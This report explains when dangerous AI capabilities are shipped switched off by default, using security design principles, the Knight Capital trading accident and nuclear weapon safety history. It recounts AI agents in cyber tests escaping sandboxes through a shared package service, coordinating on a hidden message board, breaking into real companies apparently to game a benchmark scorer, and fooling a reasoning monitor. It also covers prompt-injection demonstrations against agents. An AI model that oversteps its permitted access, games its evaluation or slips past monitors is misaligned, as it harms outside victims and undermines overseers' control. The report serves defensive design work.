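# When to deploy dangerous AI capabilities switched off by default

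## What it means to ship a dangerous capability switched off

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The version for general customers reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI limited that capability to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give other vetted security professionals access later.

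A capability is *default-off* when the developer ships it inactive and it stays inactive until someone authorized to do so switches it on. Engineers have long shipped dangerous machinery this way. A missile or a spacecraft, for example, may leave the workshop without its arming plug, a small part that technicians fit before flight. Without the plug, the warhead cannot explode and the thrusters cannot fire their toxic fuel. Shipping a capability switched off is meant to reduce accidents, but the capability may then be unavailable when someone needs it.

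### The terms

In this report, a capability is something an AI system can do. A *hazardous capability* is one that would cause serious harm if the system used it at the wrong time or on the wrong target. Examples are writing exploits and changing a live system without approval. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses the word in an older computer security sense, defining a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use some object. The distinction between ability and right is useful here because a system shipped with a capability switched off by default usually still has the ability but is denied the right to use it.

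A capability's *default* is the state it is in before anyone makes a choice about it. Defaults matter more than they seem to because most users never change them, which is the reason *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) gives for making them safe.

*Arming* is the deliberate step that moves a capability from off to ready for use, and *safing* returns it to off. Safing can be difficult when the capability is in use. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a similar case, in which an owner withdraws permission from someone who is using a file. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file has turned out to be sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may cause serious disruption. An operator faces the same problem when safing an AI agent that is halfway through changing a live database.

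Shipping a dangerous capability switched off can go wrong in two ways. One is *accidental activation*, in which the capability comes into use without any authorized person intending it, and the other is *failure to activate*, in which it stays off when someone needs it for a legitimate purpose.

### Accident and misuse

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can turn known flaws into working exploits. For these tests, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that the models found vulnerabilities, gained internet access and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while trying to obtain the benchmark's solutions.

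This was an accident in the sense used here. The testers had armed the capability on purpose, but for use inside a test environment, and no entitled person intended its use on another company's servers. Arming therefore needs a scope, and any activation outside that scope counts as accidental.

In cases of misuse, by contrast, the tool does what its operators want, and the harm comes from their purposes. ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats* recalls one such case, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, revealed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool for a large spying operation.

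A barrier against accidents can normally be much weaker than a barrier against attack. For example, a hinged cover over a switch keeps people from bumping it by accident, but a saboteur can simply lift the cover. Saltzer and Schroeder grant that careful design can make accidental bypass as unlikely as desired, but they warn against relying on such a mechanism where another user may attack it systematically.

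This division doesn't hold for AI agents, because the model itself may get round the barrier. A model that is good at finding security flaws can search for a way round much as an intruder would. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate pathways to harm. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test with decoy targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI says that these figures describe the test conditions and not normal use. Still, an adequate barrier for Sol in that setting would have had to withstand something close to a deliberate attack, although no malicious person was involved.

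The same switch often guards against both misuse and accidents. A refusal that stops a criminal from getting an exploit also stops an agent from writing one by mistake, so deciding how to prevent accidents tends to settle part of how to prevent misuse.

### Absent, locked, on request, active

"Off" is a loose word, and it covers conditions that differ a good deal in how easily they end.

| Condition | What the system can do | What separates it from use |
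|---|---|---|
| Absent | It lacks the ability | Further training or a new component |
| Present but locked | It has the ability, but a refusal, a filter or a missing permission blocks it | A change by the developer, or a failure of the lock |
| Available on request | It has the ability, and the lock opens for approved users | An arming step by someone entitled to take it |
| Active | It has the ability and nothing blocks it | An ordinary instruction |

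A single product can involve several of these at once. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, it also launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both run on the same underlying model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). If a user sends Fable 5 certain requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, the system hands them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. The capability is therefore absent from the model that answers and locked in the model the user thought they were addressing. Mythos 5 runs with some of those safeguards lifted, so part of the capability is active for the organisations that Anthropic admits to it.

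The lock is fairly thin. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes it as a configuration layer that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the model's weights (the learned numbers that hold its abilities). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) likewise presents the successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as two configurations of one model. Astra is similar. OpenAI noted beneath some of its test results that they reflected the access of approved defenders and "not the default production configuration".

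Developers often switch a capability off by locking it rather than removing it, for two practical reasons. One trained model can then serve both kinds of customer. Trying to remove the dangerous knowledge would also probably damage the model's useful abilities, because patching a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. The locked capability is still in the model, however, so a fault in the lock can be enough to release it.

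A developer can also offer levels of access between fully locked and fully unlocked. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted security professionals has a Blue tier for general defensive work and a Red tier for more specialised work, including offensive testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports an OpenAI test that used sensitive requests, such as bypassing authentication or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests in its general version and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the external filters that screen requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95%.

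The 1.5% shows that a locked capability still gets through occasionally. The small rise to 2.0% shows that the refusals OpenAI had trained into Sol were enough on their own to keep nearly all of the capability off, at least for these requests. The figures don't show how much the filters would have stopped without those refusals. The jump to 95% is harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber further for security work, so some of the gain may come from new skill rather than from removing restrictions. The company repeated the pattern with Astra in November 2026, when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained to find and test exploitable flaws. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that at first only selected, approved Red customers can use it.

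### Permission as the starting point

The classic argument for default-off comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who list "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms and credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, the designer starts from no access and states the conditions that allow it, rather than starting from open access and listing what to forbid. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to come in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

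Part of their reasoning is that the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer if access to those is denied by default. Their stronger argument is that mistakes are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission than in one that forbids things. A faulty granting mechanism tends to refuse someone who ought to get in, and that person will complain, so the designer will fix it. When a forbidding mechanism is faulty, it tends to let someone through. Nobody complains about that, and in normal use the hole may stay open for years.

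Many AI safeguards do not fit well with the rule that access should be denied unless someone grants it. A model that refuses dangerous requests, or a filter that catches them, has to recognise what is dangerous in order to block it. If a request falls outside what the developers anticipated, the model answers it, and the user has no reason to report a fault. By contrast, an agent with no login for the production server needs someone to issue one, so an oversight leaves it unable to act there. A product's makers can therefore describe it as default-off even though it depends on a list of forbidden things.

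The argument also assumes that somebody regularly tries to use the function. If a payroll file is wrongly locked, someone notices on payday. But a capability meant for emergencies may go unused for years, and in that time a fault that keeps it off is as hard to notice as one that leaves it on.

### When off is not harmless

In a *fail-safe* design, a fault leaves the system in its least harmful state. For example, tension in a lift's cable holds the brakes off, so the brakes engage if the cable snaps. Air pressure holds a lorry's brakes off, so a serious leak stops the lorry. Default-off is a different property, which concerns the system's state before anyone has touched it.

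An AI capability can be off by default without being fail-safe. Suppose a filter checks every request, and the server running it crashes. If the surrounding software treats the lack of an answer as approval, the capability is now on for everybody. A fail-safe system would treat it as a refusal, which keeps the capability off but temporarily inconveniences some users.

Lifts and lorries can fail safely by stopping. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its designers use redundancy instead. For example, they install three identical systems and compare their outputs, so that the aircraft can keep flying when one fails. The least harmful state can also depend on which harm the designer wants to prevent. A door that unlocks when the power fails lets people escape a fire, but it also lets anyone walk in.

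OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions. When the monitor halts a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who use the model through the API, the interface for other software, the task stops. Stopping does little harm if the agent was drafting a memo, but it could do a lot if the agent was halfway through shutting an intruder out of a network.

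*Fail-deadly* designs, by contrast, deliberately make a dangerous capability easier to use when something breaks down. Under British nuclear policy, for example, letters of last resort pass the authority to strike to submarine commanders if they lose contact with their command, so an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the people who would order it. Such a design makes sense only where failing to act is the worst outcome.

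### Never and always

Designers of nuclear command systems call the underlying conflict the always/never dilemma (Feaver, 2017, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a United States Senate committee). Deterrence requires that the weapons always be usable on a valid order, even after a devastating attack. But even one detonation would have such grave consequences that nobody must ever use them by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one requirement can weaken the other. Giving junior commanders advance authority to fire may defeat a surprise attack, but it raises the risk that someone confused in battle will fire. Too many safeguards, however, can leave a system that will "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe".

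Switching a capability off by default creates a milder form of this conflict. A dangerous capability should never act unintentionally but should always work when someone legitimately needs it, and an extra lock makes unintended use less likely but legitimate use somewhat less reliable. Both problems occurred in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models used their exploit-writing ability where nobody wanted it, and Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models while they dealt with the break-in, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine.

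Some measures improve both safety and usefulness, mostly by distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate use more accurately. OpenAI says Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Yet the company expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and it warned that they might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. More accurate safeguards make the tradeoff less severe, but someone still has to decide how strict they should be.

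Strict controls can also backfire. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from above give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about. A security team whose model keeps refusing has a similar incentive to find an unofficial route, which may have no safeguards. Feaver doubts that the nuclear dilemma has a single best solution, because the right balance changes with technology and circumstances.

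An AI developer deciding whether to ship a dangerous capability switched off would naturally start by finding the ways it could activate by accident and setting a limit on how often that may happen. The developer then estimates the risk of activation and what users lose while the capability is off, and compares the two to choose the default. After choosing, the developer builds and tests the off state, and decides who may switch the capability on and when the default should change.

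## Finding the ways a capability can switch on by accident

In 2011 new rules required American stockbrokers to control the risks of their automated trading, and compliance staff at one of them, Knight Capital, reviewed the firm's safeguards. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the staff mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the software that sent orders to the market malfunctioned. That software malfunctioned in 2012, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

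A list of controls covers only the dangers somebody has already thought of. An inventory of accidental activation instead starts with what a system could do, and to what, then works back to everything that could trigger those actions.

### Naming the capability

"Cyber" is too broad a name for an entry. In the ExploitGym tests of exploit-writing that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wanted "cyber" on but narrower things off, such as traffic to the public internet and attacks on any machine other than the assigned target. An engineer who writes "cyber: on, inside the sandbox" has nowhere to record either restriction.

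A usable entry names an action and a target, such as "send traffic to hosts outside the test network" or "delete rows in the live customer database". An action needs separate entries for two targets if an entitled person might want it on for one and off for the other. Reading a database and deleting from it also need separate entries, because that person might want one on and the other off.

For each capability, the engineer notes when it should be on and what currently keeps it off, then asks what could turn it on without anyone intending it. Judging from past accidents, possible causes include old code, settings carried over from elsewhere, the environment around the model, the text it reads, and what the model does when it gets stuck.

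### Old code and carried-over settings

Knight's order router contained a function called Power Peg. It split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

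In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old code on all eight servers, which would have made the reuse harmless. But a technician missed one server, and no procedure required a colleague to check the work.

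On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag reactivated Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders and 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares. The $460 million loss came from those positions.

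Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled", but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Staff then made the accident worse while trying to stop it. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which left the old code there to respond to the flag, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

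An AI agent could repeat this if its developers stopped using a tool but never removed it, or changed what a configuration flag means between versions. To find these cases, an engineer has to list what each flag does in every version still running. The list should include versions the team might roll back to in an emergency, since a rollback can restore a capability that a later version removed.

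A setting that was correct in one place can also carry over to another where it is wrong. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery exercise on test data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to produce live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by changing that desk's system and adding an item to a checklist. It did not check which of its other systems might send bad orders or be running on stale data. The SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repeat. An inventory entry should therefore describe a past accident in general terms ("a live system runs on test data") so that engineers look for the same fault in other systems.

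### Internet access that nobody knew was on

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompt in each test described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but internet access was on because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. The capability to send traffic to outside hosts was therefore off only according to the prompt.

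Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of one company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

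Meta and Google had similar accidents. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this, like Anthropic's incidents, to a configuration error. According to an unnamed source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it also changed the company's internal systems. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to a news report that Simon Willison excerpts on his weblog (2026).

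Irregular ran the tests in all of these cases. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several barriers at once. Each developer could have kept a careful inventory of its own systems and still missed the fault, because it lay with a supplier they shared.

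Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, which the company has since disabled. Anthropic says that each of its incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, disabling one scenario was not enough, and every environment that Irregular built needs checking. Anthropic describes the scenarios in some detail, and they do look different, so the wider check seems safer.

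The check is easy. Before a run starts, a script inside the environment tries to reach an outside address, and the run goes ahead only if the attempt fails. Anthropic lists validating internet access before testing among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Searching the logs afterwards is much harder, because a security test is full of activity that looks like an attack. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

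### Instructions misread and instructions planted

Opus 4.7's break-in also needed a second mistake: the company Irregular had invented for the model to attack happened to share its name with a real website. The instructions gave the simulated target's internal addresses as well as its name, according to Irregular, and in most runs models stayed inside the simulation. But in four of Anthropic's runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. The shared name would have done no harm on a sealed network, so an inventory should cover combinations of routes. It should also identify a target by something unique, such as an address range, because anyone could later register a domain that matches an invented name.

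Anthropic at first regarded its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it later changed its mind. In a longer assessment, it reran the models from chosen points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Clearer instructions would therefore have helped close this route for Opus 4.7 but done much less for Mythos 5, so an operator who switches models has to go through the inventory again.

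An agent may also act on instructions that its user never gave. Agents read emails, web pages and files, and a language model doesn't reliably separate the text it should work on from the text it should obey. This affects consumer products such as OpenClaw, a platform on which people run personal agents. The Hacker News reports that the security company Imperva hid instructions in shared contacts and location pins, and that an OpenClaw agent carried them out without the user seeing them. Varonis, another security company, gave a test agent on the platform a mailbox of invented business data, and one ordinary email got it to forward mock passwords and a fake customer list to an outside address. OpenClaw's developers have patched the flaw that Imperva found, but no patch fixes the weakness in the Varonis test, so the remedy there is to limit what the agent can do on its own.

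Assistants from large developers have had the same problem. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes how researchers at the security company Tenable found several ways to use Gemini to steal data.

These were demonstrations by researchers, and a real attacker would be committing misuse. The route still belongs in an inventory of accidents because the person authorized to switch on the capability never did so. The text needn't be malicious either. In a setup guide for new staff, "reset the database before you begin" is good advice for a developer's laptop but disastrous if an agent follows it on a live server.

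### When the model goes beyond its task

Sometimes a model does something unwanted even though its environment is set up as intended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

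In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had not given its models internet access. It ran each ExploitGym agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet, where the agent could install software only through an internal package service. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had removed the classifiers that normally block high-risk security work to measure the most the models could do. The models also ran without the system prompts and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. Exploit-writing was therefore switched on, and the sandbox was almost the only safeguard left.

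The trouble had started two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and others began to find such notes and reply. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given many research jobs the same credential for the package service. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of the activity.

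In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. OpenAI then found the intrusion, blocked the flaw the agents had used and stopped giving new jobs the shared credential. It resumed security tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and by 9 July they had found a different flaw in the same service.

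Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems using login details they found exposed online and flaws in the systems themselves. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single server to controlling several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be involved until 20 July, after an unrelated alert about activity inside its network.

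Researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

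OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. By its account, agents had found a way to produce the expected answers within hours, but assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which METR understands OpenAI's scorer did not make.

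Both accounts point to impossible tasks as a trigger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents that worked for longer were more likely to probe the sandbox. An engineer making an inventory should therefore ask what the agent will try once every permitted method has failed. Giving the agent an unsolvable task in a sealed environment is a direct way to find out, and Anthropic has since added such a test to its pre-release testing.

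### Flaws that nobody has found yet

An inventory could have caught this accident even though nobody knew about the flaws that let the agents escape. Anyone could have seen that the agents had access to the package service, which had access to the internet. The inventory could therefore have included the entry "send traffic to outside hosts, through the package service", which would have stayed open after OpenAI fixed the first flaws. OpenAI now accepts that cutting off direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that lead outside.

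The entry would also have given staff a place to record the early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them, and the company concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. In early July its responders repaired what they had found, much as Knight did after the test-data error, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

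What agents leave behind after one accident can also cause another. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Cleanup therefore has to remove anything an agent has written or stored, as well as fix the flaw it used.

### Would the normal safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products "would have detected" the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. This is a weaker claim than saying they would have prevented it, and the supporting evidence is uneven. OpenAI found that its filters would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym work. But the testers had asked for that work, so the filters would have stopped the test along with the accident. The result doesn't show that the filters can distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

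Two other results are more relevant. In a new test based on ExploitGym, the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and METR's remit did not include checking the company's report.

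Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents. The security filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, and the automatic review in its coding product would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on the model's own account can fail for the same reason as the model, so an inventory should not count the model and the monitor as separate barriers.

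Both companies had switched these safeguards off on purpose, which was sensible because testing what a model can do requires leaving it unrestricted. But this means developers give their most capable models the fewest barriers during testing, so the inventory has to cover test environments as well as the finished product.

### An inventory for an invented coding agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to fix bugs. The agent reads bug reports, edits code, tests its changes on a staging system (a private copy of the website) and proposes them to a human reviewer. It installs software through a package service shared with other teams. Part of its inventory might look like this.

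| Capability | When it should be on | Route | How it could happen | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change records in the live customer database | When the on-call engineer approves | Misconfigured environment | Someone copies the live database's address into the staging settings | Before each run, try to log in to the live database from staging and confirm that it fails |
| Send traffic to hosts outside the staging network | Never | Model exceeds its task | The agent cannot find a file it needs and reaches the internet through the package service | List everything the package service can reach, and set the agent an unsolvable task in a sealed copy |
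| Delete files belonging to other teams | Never | Misread instruction | "Remove the old build" matches two folders | Require full paths in any instruction to delete |
| Send customer data outside the company | Never | Planted instruction | A bug report contains text telling the agent to email an order history | Submit bug reports with harmless planted instructions |
| Put code on the live website | After a human reviewer approves | Inherited setting | The agent runs under the build server's account, which can publish without review | List what the account can do, whatever the agent's own settings are |
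| Issue refunds | Never, since the shop retired this function | Old code revived by a reused flag | The old refund flag now turns on logging, but one server still runs the earlier version | Delete the refund code, and compare versions on every server and in every backup |

Several of these faults could occur together. If the build server's account can also write to the live database, that one wrong permission makes the faults in both the first and fifth rows possible, even though the rows describe different capabilities and different checks. The engineer should mark those rows as sharing a cause, because otherwise anyone who later estimates the risk will treat them as independent.

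## How nuclear weapon designers set a limit on accidental arming

An inventory lists the ways a capability could switch on by accident, but someone still has to decide how rare such accidents must be. Nuclear weapon designers have worked on this question longer than anyone else, and much of their reasoning is now public.

### Arming in flight

In early August 1945, Captain William Parsons, the naval officer responsible for the Hiroshima bomb during its flight, watched loaded bombers crash on take-off from Tinian, the Pacific island where the bomb was stored. The bomb worked like a gun, using a propellant charge to fire one piece of uranium into another. If the plane carrying it crashed and burned on the runway, the fire could set off the charge and destroy the base. Parsons decided to leave the propellant out and load it himself once the plane was in the air.

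The bomb also had an electrical safeguard, a green plug that shorted its circuits until someone swapped it for a red plug that completed them (Donnell, 2011, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*). Donnell works at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons as complete systems.

Parsons made take-off much safer for everyone on Tinian, although a violent impact might still have driven the two pieces of uranium together. In exchange, he accepted a higher risk that the bomb would fail, because he had to do delicate work in a cramped bomb bay and a mistake could have stopped it from working. He used his judgement to make this trade for one bomb and one flight.

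### From removable cores to switches

American weapons kept a version of this arrangement into the 1950s. The nuclear material sat in a removable capsule. According to Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012), crews stored the capsule apart from the bomb and usually inserted it during the flight. Until they inserted it, the capability was absent in the sense used earlier. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, counts five accidents in 1950 alone, but says these early ones carried no risk of a nuclear explosion because the core was separate.

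However, capsules were hard to keep track of, exposed workers to radiation, and were useless for missiles, because nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight. The air force also wanted some of its bombers ready to leave at once. So in the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons, which left the factory with the nuclear material already inside. The capability was now present but locked by switches and other devices that kept electricity away from the explosives.

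In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate for a detonation to occur. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) also describes a 1958 briefing in which an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero".

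### How many accidental explosions to tolerate

Military planners had already started to look for a numerical limit on accidental explosions. In 1955 an Army office studied the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years and worked out what size of nuclear explosion would have done similar damage. It plotted how often disasters of each size had happened. The office reasoned that since the country had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

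The Army study does not seem to be publicly available, but the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a military agency, summarised it two years later in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* includes a legible copy of the peacetime rates. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

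| Size of explosion | Acceptable accidents per year | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1–10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |
| 10–100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1–10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years |

Adding the rows together gives about one accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years, most likely a small one. Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, noticed that the allowed rate is roughly inversely proportional to the area an explosion would destroy. That area grows with the two-thirds power of the bomb's energy, so a bomb ten times as powerful destroys about 4.6 times the area, and its allowed rate of accidental explosions is about 4.6 times lower.

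Hellman thinks the planners were careless. He assumes they wanted accidental explosions to kill no more Americans per year than natural disasters, which he estimates kill about 500. With one accident every 100,000 years, the largest bomb would then have to kill 50 million people, roughly a third of the population at the time. But according to the 1957 report, the peacetime rates are only about a tenth of the rate of natural disasters, which reduces Hellman's figure to 5 million, a more believable toll for a very large bomb on a big city.

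The 1957 report raises a better objection, which is that natural disasters are the wrong comparison. People tend to see an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame the military and its scientists for an accidental nuclear explosion. The resulting political pressure could curtail the weapons programme, and people might even mistake the explosion for an enemy attack. The Army's method counted deaths and damage but not these other consequences.

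### From a national rate to a limit for each weapon

An engineer can't design a bomb to a national accident rate, so the 1957 report converted the rates into a limit for each weapon. If the country will accept *A* accidents per year, and owns *N* weapons that each last *L* years, the highest acceptable probability for one weapon over its life is

P = A × L ÷ N

The report assumed that each weapon would have a life of ten years. The government has censored its stockpile figures, but if there were 1,000 weapons of 1–10 kilotons, the acceptable probability for each would be 0.008 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or one in 12,500. If the stockpile doubled, that probability would halve.

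The report recommended a stricter goal: each weapon should have less than a one in 10 million chance of exploding accidentally over its life. This included explosions caused by mishandling and sabotage. Earlier requirements had often left out human error, which according to the report gave an unrealistic picture of safety. Based on what it described as educated guesses, the report estimated that faulty components would cause only about a tenth as many accidental explosions as human error.

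But the report allowed much looser limits if meeting the goal would make a weapon militarily unusable. A ready weapon, such as one loaded on a bomber, could have a one in 50,000 probability of exploding accidentally if it was larger than 10 kilotons, and one in 10,000 if it was smaller. The report calculated that the one in 10,000 limit left a 22% chance of at least one accidental explosion among ready weapons of 1–10 kilotons during the ten-year period.

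Weaver cites higher figures from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. Once the weapons were on planes, the chance of an accidental explosion per decade was supposedly one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100% for an atomic bomb. These figures seem to come from an earlier step in the 1957 calculation, which the report rejected as too lax for smaller weapons.

The planners worked in a sensible order. They chose a tolerable total risk, divided it among the weapons, and then asked what the design had to achieve. However, they set looser limits for weapons loaded on aircraft, which were more exposed to crashes than weapons in storage.

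### The crash at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a structural failure in its right wing. It was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, both with their arming switches set to "safe". According to the Los Angeles Times article *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), one of them could have caused an explosion 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

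Engineers from Sandia examined what was left, and the National Security Archive has published their report. As the aircraft broke apart, its movements pulled out safety pins that normally only a person would remove, including those on the generators that powered the bombs' circuits. This started the sequence in both bombs that leads to detonation.

The first bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb landed almost undamaged. Its arming switch was still at "safe", which kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery that a detonation requires. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts inside.

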